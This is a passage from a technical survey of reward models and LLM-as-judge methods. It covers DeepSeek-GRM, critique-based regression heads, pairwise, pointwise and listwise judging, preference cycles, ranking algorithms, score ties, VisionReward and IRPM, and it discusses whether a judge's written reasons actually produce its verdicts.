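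On RewardBench, the DPO-trained judge scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for a judge that learned from the same pairs but answered "A" or "B" directly. Voting over 32 samples added 3.8 points on this benchmark, more than the 3-point difference between the judges, so a single analysis may not have beaten the direct answer. Reasoning helped more clearly after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the judge that wrote analyses scored 87.2% and the direct judge scored 70.8%.

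A stronger model's analyses were at first a poor substitute for the judge's own. A Llama judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's analyses scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback, and two further rounds of training on analyses it wrote itself raised its score to 71.7%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that training a model on analyses unlike its own writing teaches it patterns it can't reproduce on unfamiliar tasks.

### DeepSeek-GRM and reinforcement learning on verdicts

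If a judge learns best from its own analyses, reinforcement learning is a natural next step, since the judge keeps writing new analyses as it improves. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues built at DeepSeek, also writes its own criteria, which they call principles. For the egg question, it might first write that the timing must suit a soft yolk and that the instructions should be easy to follow. It then critiques the answers under these principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

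The idea came from a small experiment with Gemma 2 27B on a difficult section of RewardBench. The model scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o, which the team had filtered to keep only those that led to correct scores. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles and 1.7 points from the filtered set. Good principles helped, but models could not reliably write them without training.

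In the first of two training stages, pretrained models write principles, critiques and scores for labelled examples. The team discards attempts whose scores disagree with the labels, along with examples that every attempt gets right, and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. Because every attempt fails on some hard examples, the team sometimes reveals the best response in the prompt. With this hint, the models occasionally take shortcuts in their critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

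The second stage uses GRPO, with the judge itself as the policy. The judge writes several evaluations of the same responses, and a simple rule rewards each one:

- With two or more responses, the reward is 1 if the best response gets the highest score.
- With a single response, the reward is 1 if the score matches the label.
- In all other cases the reward is −1.

The rule does not assess the principles or the critique, so they improve only because better ones lead to correct scores more often. Removing the principles from the finished method lowered the average of four benchmark accuracy scores from 69.9 to 67.5. *Think-RM* similarly fine-tunes a model on long chains of reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward.

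Voting in DeepSeek-GRM means adding up scores. The model evaluates the responses k times, in a new random order each time, and each response's final score is its total. With 32 evaluations, totals run from 32 to 320, a much finer scale than 1 to 10. A second model, the meta reward model, can screen the evaluations first. Its regression head estimates whether each evaluation's principles and critiques are correct, and only scores from the better half of the evaluations are added up.

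| Number of evaluations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 70.6 |
| 32 | 71.0 |
| 32, better half only | 72.8 |

Most of the benefit of voting comes from the first eight evaluations. The best result depends on a regression head that scores the critiques rather than the responses. Longer reasoning alone was less useful. On a 300-example sample of RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had completed only the first stage of training.

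### Critiques that feed a regression head

Critique-out-Loud (Ankner et al., 2024) combines a written critique with a continuous score from a regression head. The model first writes a critique of the response, and the head then computes the score from the prompt, the response and the critique. Ankner and colleagues trained the model on critiques from a more capable language model and trained the head with the Bradley-Terry loss.

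The head's accuracy depends on the quality of the critiques it receives. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reports that a reward model built on LLaMA 7B scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions without critiques and 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. With critiques from the small LLaMA 2 7B Chat, its score fell to 43.1%, below chance.

Hybrids also seem to gain less from voting. Liu and colleagues rebuilt Critique-out-Loud on DeepSeek-GRM's backbone with all the compatible training data. Averaging over eight critiques raised its accuracy from 68.5 to 68.8, while DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7 points from eight evaluations. The critiques varied a great deal, but the head gave nearly the same score each time. Zhang and colleagues also object that a separate head rules out training one model to solve problems and verify solutions with a single loss.

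### Why probabilities collapse after reasoning

A token probability is a useful graded score when either verdict is still plausible, but a written analysis usually settles the verdict before the model gives it. If the analysis ends by stating that twelve minutes gives a hard yolk, the next word is almost certain to be "No", and the probability of "Yes" is close to 0. Another analysis of the same answer might overlook the yolk, and the probability of "Yes" would then be close to 1. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in which analysis the model writes.

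Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this by comparing the spread of the verdict probabilities when the model did and did not write a brief explanation first. The table gives the standard deviation, with all scales converted to 0 to 1, and the RewardBench accuracy when the judgement is the mean of the distribution.

| Judge and task | Spread without reasoning | Spread with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
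|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | 0.103 | 0.039 | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one response | 0.101 | 0.060 | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.065 | 0.002 | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between two | 0.318 | 0.215 | 68.6% | 74.2% |

Reasoning narrowed the spread in every case, and it usually lowered accuracy when the judge gave scores. But when smaller models had to pick the better of two responses, reasoning helped more than the lost spread hurt. These judges weren't trained to score this way, and each wrote only one explanation, so the results aren't evidence against trained judges that average over many analyses.

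Such averaging can restore a graded score, but slowly. Suppose that 70% of a judge's analyses of an answer end in "Yes", each with a probability near 1, and the rest end in "No". A single sample gives a score of about 1 or about 0, and never 0.7. The average of K samples has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / K)

If 70% of a judge's analyses of an answer end in "Yes", the average of 32 samples has a standard error of about 0.08. If 80% of the analyses of a second answer end in "Yes", the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.11, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1, so the judge would often rank the two answers the wrong way round. Reducing the standard error of the first answer's score to 0.02 would take about 525 samples.

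Scores from 1 to 10 ease the problem because each sample carries more information than a yes or no. Token probabilities also remain somewhat useful after reasoning. For comparison with DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues trained another generative judge on the same backbone. Combining eight of its votes raised accuracy by 0.6 points when the votes were unweighted and by 1.1 points when they were weighted by token probability.

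### What generated judgements cost

Generating thirty-two critiques of 200 tokens each requires 6,400 tokens for one judgement, while a regression head generates none. A server can generate the critiques in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Scoring directly from token probabilities avoids this extra computation because the model processes the input only once, but it also omits the reasoning.

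Training also takes more work, because developers must generate and check example analyses. When the examples include images, the vision-language model writing the analyses may describe things that aren't there, so Zhang, Miao and colleagues run an object detector on each image and give the model its findings. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed set of analyses, but the judge must write several for every training example.

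A generative judge may also leave out the score or put it in the wrong format, which can't happen with a regression head, so developers have to train for the format as well. Liu and colleagues do this by penalising the judge more heavily for drifting from its starting model.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

Advocates often present the written analysis as an explanation that people can check, but a judge may reach its verdict on other grounds and write reasons that only sound plausible. The collapse of the probabilities shows that the verdict follows closely from the analysis, but the model may have been leaning towards a verdict from the start and written the analysis to fit.

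In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that judges often give flawed reasons for correct verdicts. They compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs of responses. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. In one example, a judge correctly preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but it praised the answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human critic had preferred the first answer because the second contained historical errors.

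Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this problem to the binary form of the task. A judge choosing between two outputs is right about half the time even if its reasoning is poor, and reinforcement learning on verdicts rewards these lucky guesses as much as sound judgements. In mathematics, a correct answer is strong evidence of correct reasoning because a problem has so many possible answers.

The percentages depend on how well another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched critiques. Its best settings agreed with human labels on 92% to 94% of a test set of only 49 critiques. A judge that gives a valid reason the human critic did not mention could also count as flawed. The percentages measure whether the reasons are sound and don't show whether they caused the verdict. To test for causation, a researcher would have to change the analysis, leave the rest of the input unchanged and see whether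 the verdict changed.

Two earlier findings suggest that reasons written to fit a known verdict make poor training material. The shortcuts in DeepSeek-GRM's critiques appeared when the prompt revealed the best response. Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on analyses written by a model that already knew the correct verdict. This judge matched their best reasoning judge on familiar data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They attribute the poor RewardBench result to the unfamiliar style of the analyses, so it is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

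The main response so far has been to reward the reasons as well as the verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a method in which a wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main points sufficiently match those of a human critic. Two judges trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more accurate than the same models trained on verdicts alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the method also trains a separate regression model to predict the reward for examples that lack a human critique.

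The human critique matters here because language models are unreliable at recognising bad reasons without it. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 49%. This also weakens the claim that a written analysis is easy to check, at least when another model checks it.

*EnGRICH* (2026), from October, continues this work with a more detailed way of comparing critiques. GPT-5.5 turns a human critic's feedback into a checklist of separate points, extracts the claims from the judge's critique and pairs the two sets one to one. If a is the number of claims, h the number of checklist points and M the total strength of the matches, then

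F1 = 2M / (a + h)

A critique with five claims, three of which fully match points on a four-point checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. Adding claims lowers the score unless they match something on the checklist, so a judge can't do well by listing every possible fault.

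## The case for comparing two outputs side by side

GRAM and PairRM use different readouts, but both receive two answers in one input. The case for comparing answers side by side is therefore separate from the case for having a judge generate text. It depends on whether seeing one answer helps a judge evaluate the other.

### What the second answer adds

Suppose two answers to the egg question give the same advice on the pan, the heat and the cold water, and differ only in the cooking time. A pointwise judge must reduce each answer to a score, so that difference has to show up as a gap between the two scores. A pairwise judge has both answers in its input, so it can compare "twelve minutes" in one directly with "six minutes" in the other and base its verdict on that difference.

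The contrast can also expose an error. In the cable-bill problem, one solution might give a saving of $42 and another $34. They can't both be right, so the judge has a reason to check the step where they diverge. The contrast won't expose an error that both solutions make.

A pairwise judge also needs no stable private scale, whereas a judge that scores answers separately must mean the same thing by a 7 every time. Suppose its score is q + c + e, where q is the answer's quality, c is how lenient the judge happens to be in that run, and e is other noise. If c has a standard deviation of 1 and e has one of 0.5, the noise in the difference between two separately written scores has a standard deviation of

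√(2 × 1² + 2 × 0.5²) = 1.58

If the judge scores both answers in one run, c cancels and the figure falls to 0.71. The argument applies to judges that sample their scores, not to ordinary regression heads.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that comparisons tend to be more stable and closer to human judgement than absolute scores, but the advantage seems to depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave the same models the same pairs of responses in both formats. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preference labels, GPT-4o's best accuracy was 87.3% when it compared responses and 83.6% when it scored them separately. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, did better with separate scoring, where it reached 81.6%, than with comparison, where it reached 75.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suspect that only a stronger judge can use the extra context. When the smaller models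 scored both responses in one input instead of naming a winner, their accuracy on MT-Bench matched or exceeded that of separate scoring.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The idea that people compare more reliably than they rate is much older than language models. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgement. In his account, an object produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and a person choosing between two objects picks the one with the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, Case V, the impressions of A and B are independent and follow normal distributions with means μ_A and μ_B and the same standard deviation σ. Then

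P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure, with the logistic function in place of Φ. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) names these two models as the foundations for turning comparisons into a ranking.

Education researchers adopted the method for work that is hard to mark against a rubric. For example, in the CLEAR dataset, which *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses, teachers saw two school texts at a time and picked the one they thought students would find easier to understand. The dataset's creators used these choices to compute a Bradley-Terry score for each text.

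This tradition supports only part of the case for pairwise judges. Thurstone assumed that every object has a position on one scale, and he used comparisons to find it. A reward model trained on comparisons can learn such a scale and then score each output on its own. The strongest formal argument for a pairwise judge is that some preferences can't be represented on a single scale.

### Preferences that form a cycle

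If a judge gives each answer a single score, its preferences must be transitive, meaning that if answer A scores higher than B, and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A pairwise judge computes a joint function f(A, B) of both answers, and its values for A against B and B against C don't constrain its value for A against C. It can therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Such a cycle can arise from reasonable judgements. Suppose three answers to the egg question rank as follows on three criteria, where 3 is best:

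| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A reader who prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria can have preferences that form a cycle, choosing A over B for accuracy and warmth, B over C for accuracy and brevity, and C over A for brevity and warmth. The same cycle appears if three readers each care about a different one of these criteria and settle each comparison by majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

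A Bradley-Terry model can't fit a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The score gaps s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A would all have to be positive, but they add up to zero. If the three preferences are equally common in the training data, the loss is lowest when all the scores are equal, which gives each answer a 50% chance against any other. Unequal scores can get at most two of the three comparisons right.

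### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a reward model that can represent cycles without processing every pair of outputs. Their General Preference Model (GPM) gives each output a vector in place of a score. In the smallest version, output i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds that it beats output j are

s(i beats j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

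Swapping the outputs changes only the sign of the log-odds, so the model has no position bias. If b is the same positive constant for every output, the formula becomes b(aᵢ − aⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model again. If the vectors instead lie on a circle of radius 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from i to j. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from each output to the next is 120°, including from C back to A, so each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of about 70%.

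Larger versions sum several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers are enough to represent any set of preferences among k outputs.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They created each cycle by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example by preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same backbone scored between 50% and 63%. GPM can therefore learn cycles, but because they constructed the cycles themselves, the test doesn't show how often cycles occur in people's preferences.

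GPM also beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench when both had the same training data and backbone. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% with Gemma 2B, and 91.9% against 90.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. These are GPM's best results from four vector sizes, though every size beat the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles in the test can't explain the improvement, because single scores can always put a preferred and a rejected response in the right order. GPM's larger head or its prompt-dependent weights are more likely explanations.

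GPM also separates two arguments that advocates of pairwise judging often combine. The first is that pairwise judging can represent cyclic preferences. GPM can do this too, although it computes each output's vector in a separate run, so a cycle requires a score that depends on both outputs but doesn't require the model to read them together. The second is that a model can use one answer to find an error in the other, which GPM can't do because it processes each answer separately.

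Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness in this design. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C. In the two-number version, D beats only the answers that lie less than half a turn ahead of it, and three answers spaced evenly around the circle never all do. Longer vectors solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which the problem returns. Their own model adds an ordinary score r to GPM's formula:

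s(i beats j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic term

A high enough score lets D beat all three answers without disturbing the cycle among them. Accuracy rose by only 1.23 percentage points on RewardBench 2 with Gemma 2B.

### Real preference or judge error?

Cycles also appear by chance. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from groups of three language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive in 21% to 23% of cases, not far below the coin-flip rate. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% when the three language models differed widely in ability and 8% when they were similar. For long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements,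 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's.

Position bias explains some of these cases, but Xu and colleagues still found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts when swapping the responses changed none of them. Brocai and Becker ran every comparison in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. With this method, none of their six judges had a measurable rate of full cycles on two sets of 200 school texts. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were of the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C". These are not necessarily mistakes, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. They also did little damage to the final ranking. Gemma 3 4B had them in 27% of triples on CLEAR and GPT-5.4-nano had inconsistencies of any kind in 11%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

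More data can show whether a cycle is noise. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks eight language models by how often they beat each other at games, found an average of two cycles per sample of 1,000 games but none in the full set of results.

Repetition doesn't remove every inconsistency, though. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between items in four sets: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single score per item with independent noise implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule, through full cycles or weaker inconsistencies, more than such noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and item order stayed fixed.

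Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model, like a group of voters, draws on several orderings that are each internally consistent. For jokes or moral dilemmas, these orderings might reflect different values that people hold. But city populations and half-lives have one true order, so a cycle among them must contain at least one error, even if the model repeats it consistently.

A cycle is thus more likely to be a real preference when the question has no correct answer, the verdicts stay the same in both orders and over many repetitions, and the outputs win on different criteria. Research on judges often assumes one explanation for cycles from the start. *ELSPR* (2025) removes non-transitive preferences from a judge's training data, which would also remove real ones. GPM would learn a judge's mistakes as readily as a person's preferences.

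### Turning comparisons into scores

A system that needs a ranking or a reward must derive it from the pairwise verdicts. The simplest way is to compare every output with every other and score each by the share of its comparisons it wins. If three outputs form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each wins once and all three tie.

Win counts are unfair when some outputs face stronger opponents than others. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. A win over a strong opponent then raises a score more than a win over a weak one. When every output meets every other equally often, the fitted scores give the same order as the win counts. If an output wins every comparison, its fitted score grows without limit, so the fit needs a penalty on extreme scores.

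Comparing every output with one reference output takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. The choice of reference can change the order of the outputs. It wouldn't if the Bradley-Terry model held, because the log-odds of beating the reference would then equal the output's score minus the reference's score. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 language models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using each model in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings.

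Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.814 to 0.854. After a correction for the judge's preference for longer responses, the correlation rose less, from 0.950 to 0.964.

Comparing each output with several anchors, which are fixed reference outputs of varied quality, makes the result less dependent on any one anchor. It also helps distinguish between outputs that all beat a weak anchor or all lose to a strong one. A new output needs only one comparison per anchor.

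A Kemeny ranking is the single order that contradicts the fewest pairwise verdicts, and it can be used even when the verdicts form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, three orders contradict just one verdict each, so they tie unless some verdicts count for more. Suppose A beats B in 90% of runs, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 55%. Weighting each contradiction by the strength of the preference gives the order A, B, C, because it contradicts only the weakest preference, C over A.

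Sixteen outputs can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and finding the best order exactly becomes slow as the number of outputs grows. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses a fast approximation that removes verdicts until no cycle remains. The paper treats cycles mainly as random errors. If a cycle reflects a real preference, a Kemeny ranking still contradicts part of it.

### The cost of comparing

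Ranking n outputs by comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The table gives the number of runs for 16 outputs, with anchors from outside the 16.

| Method | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each output alone | 16 | – |
| One reference | 16 | 32 |
| Four anchors | 64 | 128 |
| Eight anchors | 128 | 256 |
| All pairs | 120 | 240 |
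| Merge sort, at most | 49 | 98 |
| Knockout, best output only | 15 | 30 |

For 16 outputs, using eight anchors takes more runs than comparing all pairs, and using four takes about half as many. In general, comparing n outputs with m anchors takes n × m runs, which saves work only when m is below (n − 1)/2, so the limit for 16 outputs is seven anchors. Each run also processes two outputs, so it takes more compute than scoring one output alone. GPM runs the backbone only 16 times, then computes all 120 comparisons with simple arithmetic on the vectors.

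Sorting reduces the number of comparisons by inferring some of the results. The standard algorithm merge sort sorts small groups, then merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining output of each group. If A beats B, and B has already beaten C, the algorithm places A above C without having the judge compare them. Three outputs can still require all three comparisons, but 100 outputs require at most 573, compared with 4,950 for comparing every pair.

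Xu and colleagues use a similar idea to add a new model to a leaderboard. Their method, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, chooses each opponent according to the new model's current Bradley-Terry score. Placing a new model on a leaderboard of 20 takes about five matches instead of 19. The resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from a full tournament.

These shortcuts rely on transitivity. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the winner of a knockout is whichever answer sits out the first match. For example, if A plays B first, A wins and then loses to C. Random errors can also eliminate the best output, because a knockout never repeats a match. If the best of 16 outputs has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, it wins all four rounds only 66% of the time. Comparing all pairs gives each output 15 comparisons, so a single error matters less.

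### Judging the whole list at once

A listwise judge takes all the outputs in one input and ranks or scores them. It keeps the main advantage of comparison, because it can check any output against any other, but it processes each output only once. For 16 outputs of 500 tokens each, the list has 8,000 tokens, while comparing every pair in both orders requires processing 240,000.

*RewardAnything* presents a judge of this kind. It receives a principle such as "prefer concise answers", a prompt and a group of responses, then writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. Its training penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. The training also rewards the judge for scoring most or all of the responses and for making its ranking agree with its scores,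 because a judge that writes about a whole list can fail to do either.

Small models are poor at ranking lists of responses. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, asked 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to find the best of four responses from RewardBench 2. Average accuracy was 21.0% with listwise ranking, 19.7% with pairwise comparisons and 17.3% with separate ratings. All three are below the 25% expected from random choice, so the listwise lead is weak evidence of how the formats would compare with a capable judge. The listwise judges also had severe position bias.

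Position bias is harder to remove from a list than from a pair, which a judge can evaluate in both orders. Four outputs have 24 possible orders, and with 16 outputs a judge can sample only a tiny fraction of them. DeepSeek-GRM samples orders by shuffling the responses before each evaluation. Each extra shuffle requires processing the whole list again, and an output's score may still change when the other outputs in the list are different.

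## The case for scoring each output alone

A pointwise judge sees only the prompt and one output, so it avoids the problems caused by long lists and shuffled orders. However, it cannot compare that output with another. The case for pointwise scoring depends on what a developer gains from separate scores and whether training can make up for the lack of direct comparison.

### What separate scores allow

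Scoring n outputs separately takes n runs of the judge, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where the judge has to assess a new group of outputs for every prompt. Bai and colleagues used groups of 24 images when they trained image generators with their judge, the Thinking Reward Model (TRM). Scoring a group that size takes 24 runs, whereas comparing every pair would take 276, or 552 if each pair were compared in both orders.

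A pointwise judge can also start before the group is complete, while a pairwise judge has to wait until both outputs exist. Bai and colleagues send finished images to the judge while the generator works on the next batch. If a batch takes 6 seconds to generate and 4 to score, ten batches take 100 seconds when the steps alternate and 64 seconds when they overlap.

Position bias cannot arise when each output is scored alone, because the input contains only one output. Bai and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, the model on which they built TRM, compare edited images in pairs, and swapping the images changed its preference in 54.7% of cases. However, separate scores are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that a judge's rating of the same response varies with the random seed.

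When a judge scores each output alone, developers can store the score and reuse it. If the policy writes a third answer to the egg question, the judge runs once more, and the first two answers keep their scores. This works only while the judge, its instructions and its scale stay the same.

Sometimes there is only one output to score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests judges that mark a single student's solution against a reference answer, with partial credit for correct steps. Comparing it with another student's work would show which solution is better, but not how many marks either one deserves. Filtering also requires judging each output by itself, though one threshold may not suit every prompt.

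### When two outputs both get an 8

The main weakness of written scores is that they often tie. If both outputs in a group of two get an 8, the mean is 8 and each output's deviation from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Both advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Partial ties lose information too. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 6 give advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Training pushes the policy away from the last output but treats the other three as equally good, even if one is clearly the best. In best-of-n, the system has to choose among tied outputs at random, and a tied pair is no use for DPO.

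Adding more numbers to a scale helps less than one might expect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models score the same 15,406 responses in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five.

To measure how finely a judge distinguishes outputs, they computed an effective number of levels:

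effective levels = 1 / probability that two randomly chosen outputs get the same score

Suppose a judge gives half of all outputs an 8, a quarter a 7 and a quarter a 9. Two random outputs tie with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, so the scale has about 1/0.375 ≈ 2.7 effective levels. The table gives the range over the three judges. The last column shows how often the top-scored response was also the best, or tied for best, according to existing GPT-4 scores. Choosing a response at random would achieve this 36% of the time.

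| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Agreement on the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The format, rather than the choice of judge, explained nearly all the variation in tie rates. Judges differed more in other tests. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions a score near 10.

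### Finer scales, expected scores and averages

The longer scale reduced ties in the study by Gondara and colleagues, but a finer scale is not always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that judges agree with people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

Fewer ties do not guarantee a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ratings from 0 to 10 with true/false verdicts as rewards for GRPO, with the rest of the training held fixed. Ratings reduced ties between responses in all eight settings. Policies trained on ratings had higher average test scores in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of the other eight.

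Gondara and colleagues also fine-tuned models on responses that one judge selected under each format. They found no reliable difference between the formats, though their test could easily have missed a gap of less than three to five percentage points in win rate.

Expected scores break most ties without running the judge again. Gondara and colleagues used only the judge's most likely answer, but they note that expected scores would have made even the results of the accept/reject format nearly continuous. Expected scores suit judges that answer directly, because the probabilities usually collapse onto one answer after a judge writes an analysis.

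For judges that reason before scoring, averaging several evaluations works better. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a pointwise judge that writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. On five sets of benchmark comparisons, it gave both responses the same score 8.2% of the time. Averaging two evaluations per response cut this to 2.3%, and averaging eight to 0.47%.

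Average accuracy rose from 77.2% with one evaluation to 81.3% with eight. Because a tie earned half credit, breaking every tie correctly would have added only about four points, roughly the whole gain. Some ties must have been broken incorrectly, so averaging also corrected some comparisons that the single scores got wrong.

Scoring each output eight times removes part of the pointwise judge's compute advantage. It then needs fewer runs than comparing all pairs only when a group has more than 17 outputs, or more than nine if the pairwise judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

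### VisionReward's checklist

Another way to get a fine scale is to ask many simple questions and add up the answers. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, used 61 yes/no questions for images and 64 for videos. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer questions such as whether the image is clear or whether the hands avoid serious errors. If xᵢ is 1 for a "yes" to question i and 0 for a "no", the score is

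R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which of two images people choose. Suppose clarity has a weight of 0.4, correct hands 0.9 and a beautiful background 0.3. A clear image with correct hands and a plain background scores 1.3, and a clear image with malformed hands and a beautiful background scores 0.7. The logistic function turns the gap of 0.6 into a 65% chance that people prefer the first image. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each image's score is a weighted checklist.

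Many of the questions overlap. For example, a very clear image is also clear. Regression on overlapping questions can produce negative weights, which would lower an image's score for having a good quality. Xu and colleagues therefore set negative weights to zero and refit the rest, repeating this until the weights stop changing.

Learning the weights takes few comparisons. On HPDv2, a set of human choices between images, accuracy was 77.6% with 200 training pairs and levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000. Most of the human work went into answering the questions, with about three million answers for images and two million for videos.

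The checklist's advantage was clearest for longer videos. On six-second videos from MonetBench, a test set that Xu and colleagues built themselves, VisionReward predicted 72.1% of human preferences, compared with 62.5% for the next-best model. The test videos came from the same three generators as most of the training videos, which may have helped VisionReward. On HPDv2, VisionReward scored 81.7%, slightly below MPS, an earlier model without a checklist, which scored 83.5%.

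Separate answers also let developers control what a policy learns. Xu and colleagues kept a pair for DPO only if the better video scored at least as high as the other on every dimension, such as visual quality and match with the prompt. Choosing pairs by total score alone lowered the generator's average score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. VisionReward supplied these scores as well as the training pairs, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

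### How IRPM learns from comparisons alone

VisionReward uses comparisons only to weigh the answers. Comparisons can also train a judge that writes its own critique and score, without any ratings. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs one fixed score per output, and a generative judge may write a 7 in one run and an 8 in the next. In IRPM (intergroup relative preference modeling, originally called IRPO), Song and colleagues treat the written score as a random draw.

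For each comparison, the judge evaluates the preferred answer G times and, separately, the rejected answer G times. Let a₁ to a_G be the scores of the preferred answer, b₁ to b_G those of the rejected answer, and σ the logistic function. The estimated probability that the preferred answer wins is the average over all G² combinations:

P(preferred wins) ≈ (1 / G²) × sum over all i and j of σ(aᵢ − bⱼ)

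This average suggests a reward for each evaluation. An evaluation that gives the preferred answer a score of aᵢ could receive the average of σ(aᵢ − bⱼ) over the rejected answer's scores bⱼ, but training with this reward collapsed.

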